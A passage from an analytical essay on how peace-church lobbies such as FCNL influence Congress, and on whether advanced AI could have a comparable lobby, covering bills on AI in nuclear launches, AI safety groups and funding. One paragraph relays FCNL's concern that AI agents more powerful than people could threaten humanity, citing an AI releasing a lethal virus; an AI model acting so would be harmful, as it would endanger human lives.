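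Newer work has not filled this gap. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues tested an e-mail campaign among 119,362 supporters of Britain's main anti-Brexit group in 2019. They found that mass e-mails can affect whether people write to their members of Parliament, but did not test how the members then voted. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used records of interest groups' positions in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin because few studies had connected lobbying with a bill's final outcome. A trial that randomly assigned real lobbying on nuclear weapons would need a lobby willing not to contact half the Senate, and a lobby with a treaty at stake is unlikely to agree.

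### How politicians react to a crowd

Researchers can't randomly assign the size of a real protest, but they can vary it in news reports. In *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017), 269 Belgian politicians each watched two invented television reports about a march for a fairer asylum procedure. Nearly all were members of national or regional parliaments, and 12 were government ministers. Some reports showed about 500 marchers and others more than 5,000. The reports also varied in whether the marchers agreed on a demand, behaved peacefully and planned to march again.

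The politicians then rated the protest on scales from 0 to 10. A bigger crowd raised their willingness to act by 0.4 points and their agreement with the marchers by 0.3. A united message had similar effects. Peaceful behavior raised agreement by 0.4 but did not raise willingness to act. A march with all four qualities scored 6.4 on agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none.

The politicians' own views mattered far more. The model predicts agreement of 8.6 for the politician most favorable to asylum seekers and 2.4 for the least favorable. The crowd seemed to affect left-wing and right-wing politicians about equally, so a large protest might nudge opponents as well as supporters. The politicians reported what they thought and might do within minutes of watching, and nobody checked whether they later did it.

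Other research suggests that protest has more effect on what politicians pay attention to than on law. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected what parliament and the government paid attention to. In *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters expected an even less direct effect, in which protest amplifies concerns the public already has. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters or take up their issue inside their own parties, which would mean that a protest's effect on policy depends heavily on what happens afterward.

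### The nuclear freeze

The freeze movement had the qualities that impressed the Belgian politicians. Its followers were numerous and mostly peaceful, and the call that AFSC helped publish in 1980 gave them one simple demand. On June 12, 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest demonstration in American history up to then. That fall, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, a majority of voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Polls put public support at 70 percent or more, and major churches, unions and the Democratic Party endorsed it.

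Congress responded weakly. The House had rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983, with more Democrats in office, it passed one by 278 votes to 149. By then members had added so many qualifications that supporters of new weapons could vote for it. One amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile, and the Senate rejected the freeze that October. Cortright, SANE's former director, says the House resolution had "no policy impact".

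The movement had no obvious next step. The Democrats' presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze in 1984 and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. Most people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze evidently chose a president for other reasons. Reagan was also talking about arms control by then, which made the danger seem less urgent. The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987, and the wider movement had shrunk a good deal by the end of the decade.

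Lawrence Wittner, a historian who admires the antinuclear movement, argues that protest pushed the Reagan administration into serious negotiations. On his account, Reagan made arms control proposals partly to "steal the thunder" of the movement, and American officials were startled when the Soviets accepted them. Mikhail Gorbachev also listened to Western disarmament groups, and halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 at their suggestion. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), a study of American policy from Eisenhower to Reagan, Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest made presidents more willing to seek arms talks because it brought pressure from voters, support in Congress, and ideas that officials could borrow.

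The dates weaken the case for giving the American freeze movement the main credit. Reagan proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, seven months before the New York rally. Large crowds were already marching in Western Europe, where the United States planned to station missiles, so European protesters probably had more influence on the proposal. The Soviets accepted it only after Gorbachev came to power, when their economy was in trouble and he had his own reasons to cut military spending. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons. The movement may have made it easier for him to act on that dislike and harder for his advisers to resist, but this is a smaller claim than saying it changed his policy.

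Wittner's broadest claim is that decades of protest stigmatized nuclear weapons and made governments less willing to use them. If he is right, this matters more than any law the peace lobbies helped pass. It is also one of the hardest claims to test, because the evidence for it is the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945.

### Lobbies and movements together

There is little evidence that small lobbies decide outcomes. Hobson gets most of the credit in outside accounts of the bunker buster, and in the trials, professional lobbyists had small or doubtful effects. A small lobby might decide a very close vote by changing a few votes, but the peace churches' best-known treaty victories were not that close.

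There is much more evidence for the idea that lobbies succeed only when a movement or an event has opened the way, but some cases don't fit it. The test ban of 1963 followed years of alarm about fallout and then the Cuban missile crisis, and the ban on cluster bomb exports followed the war in Lebanon. But the campaign against the bunker buster succeeded without large protests, and Congress repealed the Iraq authorizations long after the protests against that war had ended. Some event precedes every victory, such as Hobson's anger at being misled, but if a chairman's irritation counts as an opening, the theory would fit any victory. Openings also don't guarantee success. The freeze movement drew wide public attention, but the House passed only a nonbinding resolution.

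The evidence suggests that lobbies and movements do different jobs. A movement can force politicians to pay attention to an issue and show them that many voters care about it. It is poorly suited to deciding which tests a spending bill should forbid, or to noticing when a subcommittee restores the funding. The 1992 nuclear testing moratorium came out of the narrower test-ban campaign that followed the nuclear freeze movement.

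The same organization can mobilize the public and lobby. SANE collected signatures and lobbied Congress, and FCNL brings constituents to Washington. The peace churches' particular contribution has been to keep doing the detailed lobbying work when there was no mass mobilization. That is a reason a movement might want such a lobby, but it doesn't show how much difference the lobby makes.

### Putting a price on influence

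A simple calculation shows what a lobby's supporters have to believe for it to be worth the money:

Net value = (chance of winning with the lobby − chance without it) × worth of the win − cost of the lobby

In a hypothetical campaign like the one against the bunker buster, employing a lobbyist and an assistant for three years costs $1 million, including their office and travel. A win is assumed to be worth $480 million to the public, roughly what the administration had planned to spend on the weapon over five years. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what FCNL spent or achieved.

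If the lobby raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, its expected benefit is 5 percent of $480 million, or $24 million. Subtracting its $1 million cost leaves a net gain of $23 million. If it raises the chance by only half a point, the benefit falls to $2.4 million and the net gain to $1.4 million, so the lobby is still worth having, but with much less room for error.

The value of winning is just as uncertain. If appropriators spend three-quarters of the savings on something equally wasteful, the win is worth only $120 million, and a half-point effect no longer covers the cost.

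| Increase in the chance of winning | Net value if the win is worth $480 million | Net value if the win is worth $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $23 million | $5 million |
| 1 point | $3.8 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.5 point | $1.4 million | −$0.4 million |

To break even, the lobby has to add at least 0.83 of a point with the smaller win and about 0.21 of a point with the larger one.

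Supporters of a peace lobby would object that saving money was never the main purpose. If a treaty reduces the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by one in a million, it saves an average of 100 lives. At $10 million a life, the treaty is worth $1 billion, and raising its chance of approval by even half a percentage point is worth $5 million. But a senator who thinks the treaty would weaken deterrence and make war more likely would give it a negative value. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, and the stakes are so large that the result depends almost entirely on who is right.

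Lobbyists also can't easily learn from experience which level of influence is realistic. A lobby that raises the chance of success by five percentage points changes one result in every 20 campaigns on average, and one that raises it by half a point changes one in 200. At five campaigns a year, that is one changed result every four years or one every 40. Staff could spend a whole career at a lobby without being able to tell which effect it has.

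Researchers would also have trouble detecting a small lobby's effect. Suppose reformers normally win 40 percent of the time. A randomized trial would need about 3,000 campaigns, half with the lobby and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect at the usual significance level. Detecting a half-point effect would take about 300,000 campaigns. For comparison, Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues.

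## Whether advanced AI could have a lobby of this kind

An AI equivalent of the peace church offices would be a standing lobby on advanced AI, funded by a lasting moral community that can hold it to account. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and whatever their makers build next, so military drones are only part of the subject. Many organizations lobby on AI in Washington, but none seems to have the support of a community like FCNL's Quaker meetings. FCNL has begun to work on AI, mostly on issues related to weapons.

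### FCNL's AI policy

FCNL's General Committee approved a two-paragraph section on AI for *The World We Seek* on November 16, 2025 (FCNL, 2025). In it, FCNL notes that experts have "sounded alarms about whether humans will be able to control autonomous AI systems." FCNL wants federal law to protect the public, especially children, from misuse of AI. It also wants developers to prevent harmful bias, protect privacy and intellectual property, label AI products clearly, and face civil and criminal liability for them. The only things it opposes outright are autonomous AI weapons and AI's "excessive demands on energy, water, and land."

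With this policy, an FCNL lobbyist can already oppose an autonomous weapon without a new consultation. Taking a position on a bill to license the largest models, or to stop companies from building much more powerful ones, would be harder because the policy covers neither. Its demand that any AI system be "universally available" could also count against keeping a dangerous system from the public.

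The Policy Committee went further in FCNL's *Resource Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a background document for members. It argued that AI agents would threaten human existence if they became more powerful than people, partly because they lack human values, and gave the example of an AI that develops and releases a lethal virus. The committee reported that many leaders in the field put the risk to the species at 10 percent or more. It also noted that researchers disagree about whether to pause or halt development, but didn't take a side. When members asked why FCNL wasn't calling for AI to be abolished, the committee answered that the subject required "a great deal more nuance". The paper supplements the policy but isn't part of it, so FCNL still has no adopted position on extinction.

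According to the committee, FCNL also had no one on staff who was prepared to lobby on AI, and it was unlikely to hire anyone soon. The policy was mainly meant to let staff join coalitions and sign letters, though they may also lobby if an important bill appears. A study group at the Quaker Institute for the Future has been drafting material for a fuller Quaker position, under the title "A Grave New Urgency?"

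A year later the General Committee mentioned AI in the preamble to its priorities for 2027 and 2028, but not in any of the seven priorities. It asked FCNL to consider AI in all its work, because AI's rapid development "challenges humanity's ability to monitor, guide, and regulate it." Autonomous weapons presumably fall under the priority on restricting new weapons. Any other work on AI has to compete for staff time with the subjects the committee chose. The Policy Committee considers FCNL's staff and what other groups are doing, and AI would have been a weak candidate on both counts.

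### Keeping AI out of nuclear launches

FCNL's lobbying on AI has mostly grown out of its nuclear work. In May 2023 members of Congress from both parties, including Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a ban on using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its target, with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) defined this as human control over what to hit, and when, where and how. Legis1 lists the bill among the main nuclear bills on which FCNL lobbies. Like the 1992 limits on nuclear tests, it set a condition on funding.

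In 2024 the House put a similar ban into its version of the annual defense policy bill, with FCNL's support. The final bill had only a statement of policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the statement says AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

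The change removed most of the ban's force, because a ban on spending makes it illegal for officials to pay for the forbidden thing, while a statement of policy carries no penalty. The new wording was also narrower, since it concerned how officers carry out a president's decision, not how the president reaches it. Shawn Adams, then a program assistant at FCNL, called the compromise "a positive step in the right direction" but worried about the advice a president might get. Adams wrote that in a crisis, AI could give the president ready-made decisions or mistake another country's deterrent threats for signs of a coming attack.

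Even the full ban would have forbidden something that no administration had proposed to do. The Biden administration had promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026. This made the ban easier to support but less likely to change what a president did. Its main value would have been to bind later presidents, who can drop a policy much more easily than a law.

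Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee revived the ban in June 2026. Its draft of the next defense bill categorically prohibits AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted language that largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Unlike the 2023 bill, the draft does not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. It also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for limits in the final bill.

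FCNL wanted much more from the same bill. It asked Congress to prohibit AI in nuclear launch decisions, domestic surveillance, and the development or deployment of autonomous weapons. This was one of ten requests, on subjects ranging from missile defense to compensation for people exposed to radiation.

FCNL deserves little credit for the Senate draft. Liang traces the sudden interest in military AI to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon policy. In the best-known dispute, Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* recounts that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. As with cluster bombs after the war in Lebanon,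 the lobbies already had a request ready when an event drew senators' attention to the issue.

None of these measures would limit how powerful an AI system a company may build, so a lobby could win all of them without addressing the AI safety groups' main concern.

### AFSC, the Mennonites and Quakers abroad

AFSC has approached AI through the companies that sell and use it. It asks supporters to write to corporations and hospitals that do business with Palantir, a technology company, and demand that they cut ties, because it objects to the use of Palantir's AI tools in immigration enforcement, policing and the war in Gaza. AFSC (2021) published a list of companies in the border and surveillance industries for investors who wanted to avoid them. The list included Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This continues the work that NARMIC, AFSC's research unit, did on weapons makers during the Vietnam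 War. Letters to companies about their business don't normally count toward AFSC's lobbying limit.

The Friends World Committee for Consultation, which connects Quakers in different countries, has issued its own statement on AI. Hardy (2025), in *Quakers offer AI concerns*, quotes a concern about AI's growing use "including by Quakers", so the statement is at least partly about Quakers' own conduct.

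The MCC Washington Office seems to have no comparable position. Its staff have usually started lobbying against a weapon after MCC's workers met people it had hurt, as they did in Laos. If the office takes up AI the same way, it will probably start with bombing that software helped to direct. It would have no witnesses to bring to Washington about a system that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

### The new AI groups

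The organizations that lobby for AI safety are much younger than the church offices. Encode, the oldest of the five in the table below, is six years old. The other four began in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public concern, much as many local peace groups began during the freeze campaign.

| Group | Began | Who stands behind it | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNL | 1943 | Quaker meetings and about 140,000 contacts | Lobbying Congress on many issues |
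| Encode | 2020 | Young activists | State and federal AI bills |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | A few large funders | Lobbying Congress on AI |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | A research nonprofit | Lobbying on AI safety |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Donors and online supporters | Briefing legislators |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Volunteers | Protests and appeals to legislators |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) most resembles FCNL in its methods. It has the same tax status and lobbies both parties. Legis1 puts its lobbying spending at $2.81 million, while the Longterm Wiki entry *Americans for Responsible Innovation* gives $2.1 million, presumably for a different period. ARI has recently added two first-time lobbyists and an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. FCNL has far more staff and volunteers, but they divide their time among many subjects.

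ARI may also have helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws. It helped organize a letter opposing such a ban from 260 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban from a budget bill. The ban had many opponents, and the margin was too wide to tell from the vote which of them influenced the outcome.

Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have also worked in the states. In 2024, both sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower bill, which Encode also sponsored, became law in September 2025. The two attempts together took less than two years, which is less time than most of FCNL's victories took.

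ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on the risk of extinction and the need for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI. Like FCNL's count of visits, this figure measures activity, and it combines legislators with their aides. But it suggests that congressional offices will listen to a blunt message about extinction from a group without church backing. PauseAI works more through protest, so it is closer to a mass movement than to a Washington lobbying office.

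### Company money on more than one side

AI companies are spending more on lobbying too. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, and both it and OpenAI set company records. On lobbying alone, the companies don't vastly outspend FCNL, which reported $1 million for one quarter of 2025, although that figure covered much more than visits to Congress.

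CNBC (2026) found that by the end of June 2026, the two largest AI political action committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress, an average of $1.1 million each. They had raised more than $200 million, over three times what FCNL reported spending on lobbying between 2003 and 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) describes a separate campaign by a former Trump aide. It also mentions a pledge of more than $100 million from a group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

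Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues found that money seldom decides lobbying fights, which might reassure a small lobby. But they did their interviews before the 2010 court rulings that let outside groups spend unlimited amounts on elections. They also found some evidence that money works better for blocking change, which is what companies that dislike regulation want.

Some company money supports regulation. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million on hand in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, more than twice what FCNL and its sister organizations raised in their 2025 fiscal year.

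Weapons makers didn't fund the nuclear freeze campaign, so the peace movement had little experience of taking money from the industry it wanted to restrain. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, and its gift doesn't show that it controls the group. But a group that relied on Anthropic's money would have a conflict of interest if Congress considered stopping Anthropic's next model. An opponent could also say that the group was helping Anthropic against its competitors, and a senator would have trouble telling whether that was true.

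ARI accepts no money from for-profit companies. Longterm Wiki names Inclusive Abundance Action, the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving as its main funders. This funding protects ARI from the companies' influence, but ARI could lose support if a major funder changed its mind, as the MacArthur Foundation did on nuclear weapons. FCNL doesn't depend on any one foundation in this way. ARI also isn't completely separate from companies, because its president, former congressman Brad Carson, also leads Public First Action.

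### Who would belong

Many Americans worry about AI, but a lobby needs a smaller number of people who will give money every month and visit the same congressional office every year, including the years when AI isn't in the news. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* cites a poll in which 75 percent of respondents agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 even though large majorities of the public wanted it.

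AI safety's nearest equivalent to a church is effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to put their money and careers where they will do the most good. Some members pledge to give away a tenth of their income for life. Members meet regularly, and many care about AI because of a wider moral view that they would still hold after any one defeat in Congress. But the movement is only about 15 years old, and its members cluster around certain cities and universities, as readers of the *Washington Memo* clustered around Mennonite colleges. Some members also work for AI companies, so a lobby that answered to the movement would partly answer to employees of the industry it wanted to regulate.

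Unions, parents' groups and associations of artists already have members and dues. Their members have more immediate reasons to care about AI than most people had to care about warheads. But those reasons are mostly jobs, children and copyright, so members might reasonably object if their lobbying office spent its time on extinction risk.

### What it would believe

A pacifist church opposes all weapons, so its position on a new one is settled before anyone has designed it. A position on AI is harder to settle because almost nobody wants to get rid of all AI. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, ARI wants rules like those for other industries, and FCNL wants AI that everyone can afford. A lobby could start from the principle that nobody should build a machine people can't control, but it would then have to say which machines those are, and experts disagree.

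Churches have made more progress on lethal uses of AI. In his first encyclical, released in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that decisions to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). A committee of American bishops soon repeated his call, according to Gervasini's *U.S. bishops echo Pope Leo's concern of AI use in war* (2026). The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists statements on AI by several other religious bodies. The Southern Baptists adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023, more than two years before FCNL had a policy. They are the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and Republican senators are more likely to hear from them than from Quakers.

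People who agree that a machine shouldn't decide to kill still disagree widely about what to do. Twenty religious leaders and scholars sent the armed services committees a letter in April 2026, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released. They asked Congress to require a person to review and approve every target that AI recommends, with possible exceptions for emergencies and missile defense. They also assured the committees that their traditions "do not oppose the use of technology in the defense of our nation." No Quaker, Mennonite or Brethren organization signed the letter.

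Two months later more than 100 organizations, including the World Council of Churches, went further and called on militaries to stop using AI for targeting altogether (the number is from Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*). Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) rejects the idea that a "human in the loop" can fix the problem, because a person who has to approve targets at great speed may just accept what the machine proposes. This position is closer to pacifism than the April proposal is, but further from what the Senate committee put in its bill.

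### What Congress votes on

The peace lobbies have had regular chances to stop a nuclear weapons program because the government builds the weapons and Congress must fund them every year. Private investors pay for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so no subcommittee votes each year on whether the companies may train another. A lobby that wants limits on the most powerful models therefore has to get a new law through both chambers and past the president. FCNL has been less successful at getting Congress to act than at getting it to refuse.

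Military AI is the main exception. When Axios (2026) reported on the religious leaders' letter, it described the annual defense policy bill as a possible vehicle for AI limits. Stand-alone bills can supply the text for those limits. In July a Republican and two Democrats introduced one to require human control over lethal strikes, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). But people with other aims can also try to use the defense bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported on an attempt to add an AI antitrust exemption in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

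State laws give groups that support AI regulation another chance to work by blocking legislation. When Congress considers overriding those laws, these groups only have to stop a bill, as opponents of universal military training did. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte have been pushing for a federal override, which so far has not passed. A lobby could keep opposing an override for years, but it would only protect rules that some state had already adopted.

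### Eight years in a fast-moving field

FCNL spent eight years fighting universal military training, and supporters of a test ban needed seven years to get a moratorium. AI companies release new models every few months, so a lobby that took that long could win a rule for systems no longer in use.

The bill on nuclear launches illustrates the mismatch. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2023 with autonomous weapons in mind, and three years later a ban had reached only a Senate committee's draft. By then the military had reportedly used Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president and in attacks on Iran.

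Some campaigns took less than eight years. Congress restricted cluster bomb exports 15 months after the Senate first voted the idea down, and the bunker buster fight lasted about three years. How much the difference matters depends on how long Congress has to act. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that Congress loses the ability to make a decision about AI, because a company has already built the system or the military already depends on it. The table uses illustrative rates to show the chance that Congress could still decide by the time a campaign was ready to win.

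| Length of campaign | If 5% of chances disappear each year | If 20% disappear each year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months, as with cluster bomb exports | 94% | 76% |
| 3 years, as with the bunker buster | 86% | 51% |
| 8 years, as with universal military training | 66% | 17% |

At the slower rate, a patient lobby loses about a third of its chances over eight years and is still worth having. At the faster rate, it loses five-sixths of them, and only campaigns that start with an office, allies and a list of votes have good odds. The cluster bomb campaign was fast partly because AFSC and MCC had been collecting evidence in Laos for 30 years.

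Some rules would also stay relevant longer than others as AI changes. Laws that leave nuclear launches to people, require accidents to be reported or make companies liable for harm don't depend on which model is in use. The Senate committee's draft includes a record of failures and near misses in military AI, which could be as useful for a system built in 2030 as for one in use now. A limit on models of a particular size, however, could go out of date before the regulations were finished.

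FCNL's policy calls for AI policymaking that is "continuously probing, nimble, anticipatory, and protective", but its own consultations run every two years. Its Advocacy Teams are also slow to build. Ufford-Chase reported that they held dozens of trainings around the country for the Iraq repeal, and they had existed for ten years when it became law. Existing teams can learn a new subject in an evening, however, so the time needed to build them is a bigger obstacle for a new organization than for FCNL.

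### An AI desk at a church lobby

FCNL could hire a lobbyist to work on AI, who would start with FCNL's volunteers in every state, its office near the Capitol, and a name that congressional aides recognize. At the cost assumed earlier for a bunker buster campaign, a lobbyist and an assistant would need about $330,000 a year, or 9 percent of what FCNL's lobbying arm spends. A donor could fund both positions permanently with an endowment of about $7.4 million, if FCNL withdrew 4.5 percent a year as AFSC does.

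Quakers haven't asked FCNL to lobby on AI. FCNL has just finished consulting them, and AI isn't among the seven priorities. The next regular consultation will set priorities for the Congress that begins in January 2029. If an outside donor paid for an AI desk before then, FCNL would be employing a lobbyist for work its members hadn't asked for. A senator could then treat the lobbyist as one more employee of an AI funder, which would remove the advantage of working through a church.

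FCNL could hold a special consultation, as it did on abortion, though it might again need more than a year to reach agreement. The members could start from the AI policy, and if they decided they wanted an AI lobbyist, the objection would be much weaker. But they might say that they care about autonomous weapons and data centers and have no view on superintelligence. FCNL would then have an AI desk, but it would not do what the AI safety groups hope for.

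### A secular body with members

A new organization could make AI its only subject and let its members elect the board. It would need local chapters, dues from many people, and a rule against large gifts from AI companies. If it attracted 25,000 members, as many people as supported SANE in 1958, and each paid $100 a year, it would raise $2.5 million a year. That is about two-thirds of what FCNL's lobbying arm spends on all its issues. It could also speak for people who would never join a religious campaign, including many of the engineers who understand AI systems best.

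People who join because they are frightened tend to leave when the fear passes. The freeze campaign was popular, but it merged with SANE within five years of its largest rally. Quakers who lose interest in a treaty still see each other on Sunday, but a secular AI group would have to give its members another reason to stay. Its officers might then be tempted to keep members alarmed, which would damage the reputation for accuracy that a small lobby depends on.

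AI may be harder to forget than nuclear weapons were, since people use it at work and their children use it at school. The Council for a Livable World has also lasted without a church, and its fundraising for candidates gives supporters something to do every two years. A modest AI lobby could probably last in the same way. Building a large membership would be slower and less certain, so it makes most sense for people who think the important decisions are still many years away.

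### A coalition of churches and AI groups

Churches and AI groups could also work together without creating a new organization. The AI groups would supply technical knowledge and full-time staff, and the churches would supply constituents and a claim to moral seriousness. FCNL's Policy Committee expected its staff to work this way, and the campaign against cluster bombs did much the same. A coalition needs little money and can start at once, which matters a lot if the decisions come soon.

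A coalition that recruits only a few sympathetic clergy gains religious signatures but few of the constituents who make churches worth recruiting. The April letter on autonomous weapons suggests this risk. ARI released it, and several of the 20 signers came from organizations that work on technology, including the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group with its own liaison to American religious communities. An aide could fairly ask how many churchgoers the signers represented.

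The most serious objection is that pacifists would have to compromise their beliefs. A letter that both Southern Baptists and Quakers could sign would have to accept some killing, as the April letter did when it asked for a human to approve each strike. The peace churches made a similar concession in their 2007 letter on cluster bombs. A church that writes its own letter can state its wider objection alongside its request, as Daryl Byler did on arms transfers, but a joint letter seldom includes one signer's reservations.

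A coalition focused on the most powerful civilian models would avoid this conflict, because pacifism doesn't cover systems that no army uses. But the churches would have less reason to join it, and FCNL's staff would find little guidance in their AI policy on what to ask for.
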